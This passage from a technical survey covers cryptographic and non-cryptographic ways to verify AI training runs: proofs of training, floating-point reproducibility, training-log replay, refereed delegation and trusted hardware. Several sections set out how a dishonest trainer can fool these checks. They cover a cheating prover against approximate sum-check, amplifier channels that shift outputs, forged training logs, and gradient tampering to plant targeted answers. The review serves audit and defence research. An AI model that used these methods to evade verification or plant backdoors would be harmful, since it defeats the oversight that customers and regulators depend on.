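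The prover has to keep every checkpoint in a stack until the proof is finished. Storing 1,024 checkpoints takes about 40 gigabytes for this network and would take about 29 terabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. Checking is also slow, at 0.19 seconds per step, because most of the verifier's work is sequential and gains little from a GPU.

Kaizen, from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, uses recursion instead. The paper's February 2024 version reports a test on VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with 10 million weights and 16 images per step. (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* points out that the original VGG-11 is larger.) Proving each step took 22 minutes. The proof was 1.36 megabytes and took 103 milliseconds to check, however many steps came before it. Generic recursive proofs would have taken 43 times as long and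 used at least 224 times as much memory.

At these rates, proving 10,000 steps would take about 2.4 hours with zkDL and 153 days with Kaizen. Checking the proof would take 32 minutes with zkDL and a tenth of a second with Kaizen. The networks, batch sizes and software all differ, so recursion accounts for only part of these differences. Still, a slow prover may be acceptable to a company that proves its model once for millions of customers, though probably not to one with a single auditor.

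### Fine-tuning on a frozen model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular way to fine-tune a language model with fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains only two thin matrices, whose product the model adds to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and thin matrices of rank 8 (the length of their short side), training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

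*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, now called VeriLoRA, for proving LoRA fine-tuning steps. It uses the sum-check protocol and lookup tables to prove the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. Although few weights change, the prover has to prove both passes through the entire frozen model, because the gradients depend on it.

The tests covered six models from the Llama and OPT families, run on an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Each step used a single text from C4, a public collection of English web pages. Proving a step took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking it took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. Generating the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. According to the 2025 paper, these commitments cover intermediate computations, which are new in every step, so the prover would have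 to generate them each time. If they covered only the frozen weights, the prover could generate them once for the whole run.

VeriLoRA produces a separate set of proofs for each training step, whereas VFT, the system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, folds its step proofs into one certificate. A step with texts of up to 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds to prove at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, on a server with two to four 80-gigabyte GPUs. Folding 10,000 step proofs took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. The final proof was 4.1 or 5.7 megabytes, depending on the proof system, and took less than 200 milliseconds to check. The proofs correctly failed when the experimenters secretly changed the learning rate or an optimiser setting.

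These results need some caution. Each VFT training step used 64 texts and each VeriLoRA step used one, yet a VFT step took about a tenth as long to prove. The VFT paper doesn't name its model, so readers can't tell whether a smaller model explains the difference. It also counts 10,000 steps per epoch (one pass through the data), although its main dataset of 200,000 examples would take only 3,125 steps at 64 per step.

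### Proving a reward

After pre-training, companies often train a language model to produce answers that score well with a reward model, a second network that rates answers. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) extends proofs to this rating. It proves that a score came from a committed reward model and belongs to a particular request, so a provider can't substitute a cheaper model or reuse an old score. For reward models with 1 to 8 billion weights and inputs of 128 to 1,024 tokens, generating the proof and its accompanying data took 50 to 206 seconds, and checking them took 1.9 to 5.1 seconds.

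This is a proof of inference by the reward model. It doesn't cover how the trainer uses the score to change the language model's weights, and it doesn't show that the reward model is well trained or unbiased. It also doesn't cover the program's conversion of text into lists of numbers, so an auditor has to check that separately. A training run might need 100,000 scores, and proving them one after another would take 58 days even at 50 seconds each.

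### The results side by side

| System | Test | Proving time | Size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 262,144 records | About an hour for the data, then under 10 minutes for the model | About 350 MB | Under half a minute, plus a few seconds for the data |
| zkDL | Image network, 10 million weights, 64 images per step, one A100 | 0.86 seconds per step | 8.7 kB per step | 0.19 seconds per step |
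| Kaizen | Simplified VGG-11, 10 million weights, 16 images per step | 22 minutes per step | 1.36 MB for the run | 0.1 seconds for the run |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA on models with 3 to 13 billion weights, one text per step, one A100 | 122 to 249 seconds per step, plus 156 to 554 seconds for commitments | 136 to 233 MB of commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds per step |
| VFT | LoRA on an unnamed model, 64 texts per step, two to four GPUs | 17 to 31 seconds per step | 4.1 to 5.7 MB for the run | Under 0.2 seconds for the run |

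The figures for zkDL are averages over stacks of 1,024 steps, and nearly all of the size is commitments.

The proving times can't be used to rank the systems, because a "step" may involve one text or 64 images. Sizes and checking times for a whole run also can't be compared with those for a single step. Two figures for the same system may measure different things. For the regression, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports 72 seconds for training and proving one pass, far less than the total of an hour and ten minutes for the separate phases. *zkLLMPoT* isn't in the table because it doesn't prove the training steps.

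### Where the time and memory go

In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) ran six proof systems, including VeriLoRA, and measured the resources each part of the work required. They trace the overhead to four causes.

One reason proving is slow is the arithmetic. AI chips multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers very quickly, but VeriLoRA's field elements have about 255 bits. A processor that multiplies 32-bit integers has to split each element into eight pieces, so one field multiplication takes about 64 small ones, plus the work of finding the remainder. Until recently, provers did not use tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that do most of the work in training. Some newer proof systems use fields of 31 to 64 bits, which suit ordinary hardware better.

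The witness is also much larger than the model because it contains every intermediate value, gradient and table lookup. For one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, while the weights take 14 gigabytes in 16-bit format. It can run on an 80-gigabyte GPU because it handles one layer at a time. The witness grows quickly with text length, since a transformer compares each token with the others. A text 32 times as long has about a thousand times as many pairs of tokens.

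The prover then has to commit to this data and later open the commitments, which means proving the value of a committed polynomial at a given point. With one common type of commitment, doing this for a single polynomial with 268 million coefficients takes 463 seconds on a high-end server processor.

In VeriLoRA, opening the commitments to a 7-billion-weight model's frozen weights took about 11.5 seconds, whatever the length of the text. Opening the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds for 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds for 2,048. Over the same range, the share of proving time spent on all openings fell from 47 to 26 per cent, because other work grew faster. By contrast, in one prover based on the layered-circuit protocol, commitments and openings took at most 5.5 per cent of the time, and sum-checks took at least 80 per cent.

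Proving a LoRA step with 2,048 tokens on a 13-billion-weight model ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte GPU but finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one. Data transfer took at most 8 per cent of the time wherever Xia and colleagues measured it, so memory capacity is more likely than data transfer to limit a proof.

Since no single cause dominates everywhere, faster hardware for one operation speeds up the whole proof less than it speeds up that operation. Xia and colleagues cite a design that made sum-check eight times as fast but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. They also made four software changes to zkLLM, a prover for language-model inference. Some saved time and others added time, and the total went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

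#### How large is the overhead?

VeriLoRA's developers put the overhead at about a thousand times an ordinary LoRA step. Xia and colleagues measured 5,000 to 11,100 times for the model with 7 billion weights, but this range looks doubtful. For 2,048 tokens they report 253 seconds of proving and a ratio of 11,100, which implies that the ordinary step took 23 milliseconds. The forward and backward passes through the full model need about 57 trillion operations, which would take an A100 180 milliseconds even at its peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second.

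The ordinary step they timed therefore probably covered only part of the model, perhaps one layer, as their zkLLM measurements do. If the 253 seconds of proving are also for one layer, a proof for all 32 layers would take more than two hours. If they are for the full model, the true overhead is much smaller than 11,100 times. Until somebody settles this, a thousandfold overhead is a reasonable working estimate, though it may be too low.

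### From one step to a whole run

The work of proving every training step grows in proportion to the number of steps (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025). At 250 seconds each, proving 10,000 VeriLoRA steps would take about 29 days on one GPU. If each step also required 554 seconds for new commitments, the total would be 93 days. Once training has produced the checkpoints, different GPUs can prove different steps at the same time, so a hundred GPUs could do the 29 days' work in about seven hours.

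This is practical for fine-tuning, but VeriLoRA uses only one text per step, so 10,000 steps cover only 10,000 texts. With 64 texts per step, proving the same number of steps could take one GPU up to five years. The verifier would also need about ten hours to check 10,000 separate proofs at 3.7 seconds each, so there is good reason to fold them into one.

Pre-training takes more steps than LoRA fine-tuning, and each step takes more computation to prove. LoRA leaves the base model unchanged, so the prover can commit to it once for the whole run. Pre-training changes every weight at every step, so the prover needs a way to commit to the new weights each time. The prover also has to prove the gradient for every weight matrix, whereas LoRA skips this for the frozen ones. This adds a third large matrix product per layer to the two that LoRA needs.

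The proof must also cover the optimiser, and with Adam each weight that changes needs a square root, a division and several range checks. In a model with 7 billion weights, LoRA at rank 8 on one matrix in each of 32 layers changes about 2 million weights per step. Pre-training changes all 7 billion, more than 3,000 times as many. The VFT paper likewise describes proofs of full fine-tuning, in which all the weights change, as still requiring a lot of computation.

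If the computing for a pre-training run costs $100 million, and proving takes a thousand times as much computing at the same hourly price, the proof would cost $100 billion. Researchers would have to make proving 10,000 times cheaper to bring that down to a tenth of the cost of training. Using more GPUs would shorten the proving time without reducing the cost.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of verification that states could use to check each other's AI development when it uses thousands of chips for months. The layers use security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic or power use, and human sources such as whistleblowers. None of them is a cryptographic proof of the whole training run. Xia and colleagues suggest keeping some of the cryptography by having the company commit to its intermediate results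 throughout training and later prove only a random sample of the steps.

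## The gap between the arithmetic that is proved and the arithmetic that is run

VeriLoRA, zkDL and Kaizen prove computations on whole numbers in a finite field. GPUs normally train language models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after nearly every operation. The two kinds of arithmetic usually lead to different weights, so a proof about one doesn't automatically cover a model trained with the other.

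### Why the order of addition matters

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a limited number of significant digits, and an exponent that sets the position of the point. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps 24 binary digits, while BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, keeps 8.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds this to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in FP32, where adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸ gives 0, but subtracting 10⁸ from 10⁸ and then adding 10⁻⁶ gives 10⁻⁶.

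A GPU splits long sums among many processors. In the backward pass of attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to each other, each processor adds its share of the gradient to a common total as soon as it finishes. The order in which they finish varies, so the same program on the same GPU can produce different last digits on each run.

Results also differ between chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that Nvidia's A100, L40S and H100 GPUs compute different output scores for the same language model. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, list several causes besides the order of addition. Some programs compute *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Random number generators on different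 chips produce different sequences from the same seed.

Training can amplify these differences because each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced. If a difference doubled every 1,000 steps, it would grow from the 24th binary digit to the first in 23,000 steps. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) recounts Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), a retrained model may also get examples wrong that it got right before.

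### What a proof about a fixed-point copy establishes

Proof systems for machine learning commonly replace floating-point values with fixed-point ones, as *ZKTorch* (2025) explains. Suppose a company trains a model in floating point and gets weights θ. It then runs a fixed-point version of the same training specification, gets θ′, and proves the fixed-point run.

If the company deploys θ′, the proof covers the deployed weights exactly. The floating-point run was then unnecessary, and customers get the quality of the fixed-point run. If the company deploys θ, the proof is about another model. It shows that the recipe and data can produce a model like θ′, but θ could have come from different data. Rounding θ to fixed-point numbers doesn't produce θ′, because the weights from the two runs differ by far more than one rounding.

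Donaghy and colleagues give some evidence of how much the arithmetic can matter. They trained the same architecture on the same data in the same order, once with 8-bit integers in its matrix products and once in BF16. After 400 billion tokens, the losses differed by about 0.2 per token, so the probabilities the two models typically gave the next token differed by a factor of 1.2. A finer fixed-point format would presumably come closer to the BF16 result, but it still wouldn't give identical weights.

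Even a customer who receives θ′ may run it in floating point. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that guarantees about a network's full-precision output don't carry over to the floating-point output that users see. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the gap acceptable in proofs of inference but not in proofs of training, where the verifier wants to know which operations the GPUs performed.

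### Making runs repeatable bit for bit

Fixing the order of every addition would give training a single correct result. FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for attention, has a deterministic mode in which processors wait their turn to add to the gradient. Qiang and colleagues report that this mode reduces the backward pass's throughput by up to 37.9 per cent. They made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast by rearranging the work so that processors wait less.

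Determinism adds less overhead to a whole training step than to attention alone, since attention is only part of the work. When Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 GPUs, the overhead was 1.6 per cent with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 per cent with 4,096 and 8.2 per cent with 8,192. Deterministic training is also used at larger scale. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic from end to end.

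Some ways of dividing the work among GPUs remain hard to make repeatable. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share each layer and must add up their partial results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the fast method for doing this within one machine isn't repeatable for messages above 128 megabytes. The two repeatable settings lost 64 and 89 per cent of the bandwidth. The researchers think a purpose-built program could avoid the loss, but they haven't built it. When users ask for bit-exact results, NVIDIA's *bridge.recipes.utils.determinism_utils*, a module of its training software, stops tensor-parallel communication from overlapping with other computation.

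An auditor may also own different chips from the trainer's, and deterministic mode doesn't make different chips produce the same results. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn therefore wrote a library that gives identical bits on CPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs. It fixes the order of sums, rounds after the multiplication as well as after the addition, and sets the tiniest numbers to zero on every chip. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how many processors share the work. The order of the training data doesn't depend on the number of GPUs either.

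They used this library to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 48 H100s in about 28 days. Making results agree across chips slows training considerably. On eight GPUs, the reproducible BF16 version ran 12.2 times slower than ordinary BF16 training in PyTorch, and the 8-bit version ran 6.8 times slower. On 48 GPUs, the 8-bit version ran 5.2 times slower. The actual run also hashed the training state at every step, and its measured speed implies a 6.7-fold slowdown.

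Repeatability gives a verifier a definite result to check, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to check it. A cryptographic proof of the same run also needs a circuit that reproduces every rounding step.

### Writing the rounding rules into the circuit

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose circuits for a combination of formats that GPUs often use in training, where products of BF16 inputs are added to an FP32 running sum. A decimal example shows how such a circuit works. The inputs have two digits, the running sum has four, and the task is to multiply 1.2 by 3.4 and add the result to 567.8.

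1. The prover splits each number into a sign, its digits and an exponent.
2. The circuit multiplies the digits of the inputs, 12 × 34 = 408, and adds the exponents. The product is 4.08, and there is nothing to round.
3. The circuit brings the product and the running sum to the same scale, here hundredths, and adds them: 56,780 + 408 = 57,188.
4. The prover supplies the rounded digits 5,719 and shows that 57,188 = 5,719 · 10 − 2. Range checks confirm that the rounding error is at most 5 and that the result has four digits. (An extra rule settles ties.)

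For the binary version, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 30 to 50 constraints for the multiplication and 40 to 60 for the addition, or about 90 in total. This total was not measured, and they give 50 to 150 as the plausible range. Functions of a single BF16 number need only about 15 constraints, because BF16 has only 65,536 values and a lookup table can hold them all. Square roots, divisions, exponentials and logarithms in FP32 take 200 to 250 each.

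Matrix products are the main difficulty. In a finite field, sum-check proves a matrix product without checking each multiplication. This does not work with floating-point numbers, and neither does Freivalds's check, in which the client compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. The two calculations round in different places, so even a correct *C* would usually fail. The circuit therefore has to check each multiply-and-add separately.

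A single matrix product in one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, for 2,048 tokens, contains about 550 billion multiply-adds, and proving it would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints. At the same rate, the matrix products of one forward and backward pass would need about 2 × 10¹⁷. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a total about 25 times higher, which their formula for single products doesn't support. They assume that 1,024 GPUs can prove a billion constraints per second. At that speed, even the lower total would take about seven years, and a real training step processes far more than 2,048 tokens. They therefore propose checking only randomly chosen entries of each matrix.

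The circuit must also match the chip, because each type of GPU has its own pattern of additions and way of rounding. At present, engineers would have to build a circuit for each type by hand. Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this their riskiest milestone and set a transformer with a million weights as the first target.

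Different number formats could make the problem much easier. Integer addition is exact, so 8-bit integer multiplication with 32-bit sums, which H100 chips support, would make Freivalds's check work again. Open-1B uses 8-bit integers in its matrix products, although other parts of its training still need floating-point operations in a fixed order. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes a 4,288-bit accumulator that can add products of 64-bit floating-point numbers exactly and round once at the end. With such hardware, a prover could use sum-check for the exact sums and then prove only one rounding per entry.

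### A sum-check that tolerates error

Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2025) change the proof system instead of the training arithmetic in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, an earlier version of which appeared at Eurocrypt 2026. In their protocol, the prover claims an approximate value for a sum. The prover and verifier may both compute with rounding, in any order, as long as their errors stay within a stated limit.

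The messages have the same form as in classical sum-check, but they contain real or complex numbers. The verifier checks that two values differ by at most a tolerance δ, rather than that they are equal. The tolerance halves in every round, so after *m* rounds it is δ/2ᵐ. If all checks pass, the verifier concludes that the claimed sum is wrong by at most some larger amount Δ.

Relaxing the checks can let a cheating prover pass by shrinking its error from round to round. Take *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*y* + 4*xy* again, but over the real numbers and with challenges between 0 and 1. The true sum is 14 and the prover claims 15, an error of 1. As before, it sends 9*X* + 3 instead of 8*X* + 3. At the challenge 0.3, the false polynomial gives 5.7 and the true one 5.4, so the error falls to 0.3. In the second round, the prover sends 0.6 + 4.5*Y* instead of 0.6 + 4.2*Y*. At the challenge 0.2, the values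 are 1.50 and 1.44, so the error falls to 0.06. A verifier with δ = 0.1 has a final tolerance of 0.025 and rejects the claim. With δ = 0.3, the final tolerance is 0.075 and the verifier accepts it.

In the finite field, a false claim stayed false unless the prover hit a lucky challenge. Here the prover can gain ground in every round. Bitan and colleagues limit these gains with results from approximation theory known as Remez inequalities, which show that a low-degree polynomial that is large somewhere can't be close to zero over much of its range. For *m* variables, degree *d* in each, and a set *S* of possible challenges, they bound the soundness error by

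*md*/|*S*| + 2ᵐ · ((*m* + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/*c*)

where *c* is about 2*d* for complex numbers and 3*d* for real ones. The first term is the classical bound. The second shrinks as the ratio δ/Δ falls, but slowly. For complex numbers and degree 2, the verifier has to make δ about 16 times smaller to halve it.

The protocol therefore needs high precision. For the product of two vectors with about a billion entries each, Bitan and colleagues calculate that Δ must be 2¹¹¹ times δ for a soundness error of 1/2, and 2²²⁷ times δ for an error below 2⁻³⁰. FP32 has only 24 bits of precision, so the prover needs several machine words for each number in the protocol. The method's main attraction is that the prover does far fewer operations at this precision than one who encodes the whole computation in a finite field.

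Gradual progress is much more dangerous after the Fiat–Shamir transformation, because the prover can retry each round until the hash produces a good challenge. Bitan and colleagues describe an attack in which each try succeeds with probability roughly (δ/Δ)^(1/*md*), or about 1 in 14 for the vectors above and a ratio of 2²²⁷. A cheater would need about 400 hashes to get through all 30 rounds, although the same settings limit its chance of fooling a live verifier to less than one in a billion. By their bound, 128-bit security for a published certificate would require a ratio of about 2⁷⁷⁰⁰. They conjecture that running many copies of the protocol in parallel would solve this without extra precision, but the general case remains unproved.

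A proof for a whole network would also need a version of the layered-circuit protocol that tolerates error. Bitan and colleagues leave this to future work because cheating provers have more options there and comparing two polynomials at a random point is no longer a reliable test. The difference between two polynomials in several variables can be tiny almost everywhere and still large in some places, so a random point may not reveal it. SNARKs would also need polynomial commitments that remain sound under approximation. Nobody has yet measured how fast an implementation would be.

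### Are approximately correct weights good enough?

A tolerance is reasonable for a single sum, because an answer that is off by a millionth is usually as useful as the exact one. The final weights of a training run are harder to check this way, because two honest runs that differ only in rounding can produce very different weights. A verifier would need a tolerance wide enough to accept both, and that tolerance might also accept a model that somebody has tampered with.

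Checking training one step at a time keeps honest rounding errors from growing between checks. The trainer commits to every checkpoint, and the verifier checks whether each is close to the result of one correct step from the checkpoint before it. However, a dishonest trainer can choose errors within the tolerance that add up over many steps. With a tolerance of one millionth per weight and 100,000 steps, it could directly shift any weight by up to 0.1 in total, which is more than the size of many weights in a language model. Training might amplify these shifts further.

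*A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) proves that errors within the tolerance can drastically change a network's output when a verifier checks the network layer by layer. The attacker adds spare channels to a network. In exact arithmetic these channels always contain zero, so the network gives the same answers as before and passes any test of its behaviour. During inference, the prover puts an error of 0.001 into a spare channel at the first layer. Each of the next 18 layers doubles the error, bringing it to about 262, and the last layer multiplies it by 0.15 and adds it to the output. This lets the prover shift an output score by 40, enough to turn any score between −20 and 20 into any other. Every layer passes its check, and none of the weights is unusually large.

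Zamir's theorem doesn't contradict the approximate sum-check, whose analysis tracks how errors pass from round to round. The theorem is about inference, but a trainer who designs the architecture could presumably build similar amplifiers into a training run. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a proof system with approximate checks for some operations, and lists bounding the effect of those checks across the whole network as an open problem.

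Exactness matters because it takes away the trainer's choice, not because exact weights are better than the many others that honest rounding could have produced. If the specification allowed any order of addition, a trainer could try a thousand orders and keep the model it preferred, as it could with a thousand seeds. A claim of approximate correctness would be meaningful if it came with a proven limit on how far the permitted errors could change the model's behaviour. Bitan and colleagues acknowledge that such limits are easy to obtain for well-behaved computations but inherently difficult to obtain in machine learning.

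## Sampling, replay, referees and trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof of a whole pre-training run would take far more computation than the run itself. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original task. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues of about 500,000 times for training. Both figures are well above the one that VeriLoRA's developers gave for fine-tuning. A verifier who accepts weaker evidence can get it with less computation. It can repeat part of the training, hire two trainers and investigate only if they disagree, or rely on a chip that signs a statement about the program it ran. Each option requires the verifier to trust somebody or accept some chance of missing a deviation, and often both.

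### Replaying parts of a training log

In 2021 Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the trainer keeps a log of the training run. According to *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), the log contains checkpoints, the indices of the records used to reach each one, and information such as the optimiser's state. The verifier loads a checkpoint, trains on the listed records and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Replaying one segment in a hundred takes about 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training.

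Different GPUs round differently, so even an honest replay rarely matches the log exactly, and the verifier has to allow a tolerance. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that divides the distance between the replayed and logged weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved by 2 units and the replayed weights are 0.02 units from the logged ones, the error is 1 per cent.

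Researchers have since shown that a trainer can forge logs that pass such tests by exploiting the tolerance and the freedom to choose the starting weights and the data. Proof-of-learning was meant for ownership disputes, and its threat model covers only forgers who spend less computation than the original run took. A company that wants to hide its training data has already paid for the real run and may be willing to pay for a convincing false log too.

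Choi and colleagues therefore require the trainer to fix the random seed and the order of the data in advance. They also add a test that needs no retraining. A language model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on than comparable new text, and this advantage fades as training continues. For each record, the verifier measures how much the advantage grew between the checkpoints before and after the segment that supposedly used the record.

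Suppose the verifier sets a threshold that 10 per cent of new records fall below. About 10 per cent of any records the trainer secretly skipped should then fall below it too. If only 2 per cent of the claimed records do, the trainer skipped at most about a fifth of them. The verifier can make this estimate from a small random sample of records.

In experiments with GPT-2 and with Pythia models of up to a billion weights, the advantage peaked just after the model had trained on the text. The tests can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the training run's computation. Choi and colleagues say that their methods are not provably robust, and that an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss a change to only a few records. The verifier must also see the data, code and weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the protocol doesn't work if some of the data is unknown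 before training, as in reinforcement learning.

### Telling tampering from rounding

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the distance between weights with a finer comparison. The system is for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. After the provider commits to its checkpoints, a public random value determines which intervals between checkpoints a committee will replay. For each interval, the committee calculates the gradient at its own end point and at the provider's, on the same batch, and looks at how the differences are distributed over the individual weights.

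Someone first runs honest training on several kinds of GPU to learn which differences are normal. The researchers used nine Nvidia GPU models and one from AMD, and set the limits at three times the largest differences they observed. They then tested providers who dropped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, secretly lowered the precision or altered the inputs. The committee caught every affected interval it replayed.

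They also tested a provider who knew the limits and changed the gradients to alter chosen answers. Without any check, this attack changed 86 per cent of the targeted answers of the 4-billion-weight language model Qwen3-4B. When the attack had to stay within OVIG's limits, it changed none. A version of Choi and colleagues' memorisation test, used alone, did not reduce the 86 per cent rate. A distance check like the one in proof-of-learning stopped the attack when the verifier compared weights after every step, but all the attacks succeeded when it compared them only every 2,000 steps. Ordinary benchmarks were of little use for detecting the attack, because changing a chosen answer moved the model's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

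Verification added 14.3 per cent to the computation in a modelled run of a million steps that trained about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. This figure assumes that checkpoints every 2,000 steps divide the run into 500 intervals, and that a committee of five replays 25 of them. A provider who cheats in one interval therefore has a 95 per cent chance of escaping detection, and one who cheats in ten has about a 60 per cent chance.

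OVIG makes up for this by requiring the provider to pay a deposit, which it loses if an audit fails. The calculated deposit is $493 if 5 per cent of the intervals are audited and $2,436 if 1 per cent are. This may deter a provider who wants to save on computing, but someone who wants to plant a backdoor in a hospital's model could value success far more highly.

Honest providers can lose their deposits too. In most tests the committee rejected almost no honest intervals, but it rejected 1.1 per cent in the worst case, when limits calibrated on one dataset were applied to another. At that rate an honest provider would fail an audit of 25 intervals about a quarter of the time, so customers would benefit from recalibrating the limits for each dataset. Su and colleagues assume that most of the committee is honest, and they exclude attacks on the optimiser's state.

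Another approach makes the auditor's results match the trainer's exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh have both parties compute with extra digits and round after each operation. This removes most differences, but values near a rounding boundary can still round differently. If one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, the first rounds to 2 and the second to 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

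The method gave identical weights across three types of Nvidia GPU, both for the image network ResNet-50 and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. Arun and colleagues say that training GPT-2 this way takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training and requires 18 megabytes of rounding records per step. They also point out that the extra digits are not guaranteed to contain every error.

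If repeating a training run gives exactly the same result, a customer who suspects cheating can ask an auditor to repeat the whole run and compare a single hash. If the hashes differ, the customer doesn't know whether the trainer or the auditor is at fault.

### Two trainers and a weak referee

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum showed how a referee with little computing power can settle such a dispute. Suppose two servers start from the same weights and run the same 100,000 training steps, but report different final weights. There must be a first step at which their results diverged.

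1. The referee asks both servers for a hash of their state after step 50,000.
2. If the hashes match, the servers first diverged in the second half of the run. Otherwise they diverged in the first half.
3. The referee continues to halve the remaining stretch. After at most 17 questions, only one step is left, and the servers agree on the state before it but not on the state after it.
4. The referee runs this one step and sees whose result is right.

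With this method, called refereed delegation, the referee accepts an honest server's result even if only one server is honest, whereas a majority vote needs most of them to be honest. Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism use similar procedures. Refereed delegation fails if all the servers collude on the same false result, because there is then no dispute for the referee to settle. Arun and colleagues also warn of shared faults, for example if both providers rent machines in the same data centre. A customer may be able to choose two independent firms, but an outsider who is asked to trust the model must also trust that choice.

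For a language model, even one training step may be too much for the referee to rerun. Verde, built at the company Gensyn, therefore continues the search within the step. Each server hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as a matrix product, and the referee finds the first operation on which the servers differ. If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the published model description. If they disagree about an input, a Merkle proof shows which value is correct. The referee has to run that operation only if the servers agree on the operation and its inputs but report different outputs. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

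Hashing every state would also burden the servers, since hashing one checkpoint of a model with 8 billion weights took about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 processor. Verde's servers save only a few checkpoints at first. If there is a dispute, they rerun the disputed stretch with more closely spaced checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints per round, four rounds are enough to narrow a dispute over 160,000 steps to a single step, and each server repeats less than 6 per cent of its training.

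Honest servers must get identical results, so Verde uses a library that fixes the order of additions. On an A100, the library made training a Llama model with a billion weights 67 per cent slower and LoRA fine-tuning of one with 8 billion weights 126 per cent slower. Two servers together therefore use 3.3 times the GPU time of one ordinary run for the training and 4.5 times for the fine-tuning. Arun and colleagues measured the slowdowns in 32-bit arithmetic on single GPUs and left training across many GPUs to future work. Large developers usually train in faster 16-bit formats, so the slowdown compared with their normal practice would be greater.

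### Chips that sign what they ran

With a trusted execution environment, nobody has to repeat the computation. The chip loads a program into a protected area, hashes the program, and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called an attestation. If the program also hashes its training data and the finished weights, the chip can sign those hashes too. The verifier checks the signature and compares the program's hash with that of the published training code.

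Nvidia's H100 has such an environment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes keys fused into the chip at manufacture, a start-up process that accepts only signed firmware, and a protected environment on the computer's main processor that checks the chip's attestation reports. The training runs once, in ordinary arithmetic and somewhat slower than usual, so the overhead is tiny compared with that of a cryptographic proof.

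In return, the verifier must trust the manufacturer's design, key handling and supply chain, and assume that nobody can break into the protected area. Ansari calls the history of SGX, Intel's version, cautionary because researchers repeatedly found ways around its protection. Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can sign statements attesting to computations that never took place. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* warns that clients lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the key of even one GPU.

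Scale is another difficulty, because frontier training uses thousands of chips. Ansari writes that GPU environments do not yet support computations spread over several GPUs, although Nvidia planned to add this in its next generation. This account relies on earlier reports and may be out of date for the newest chips.

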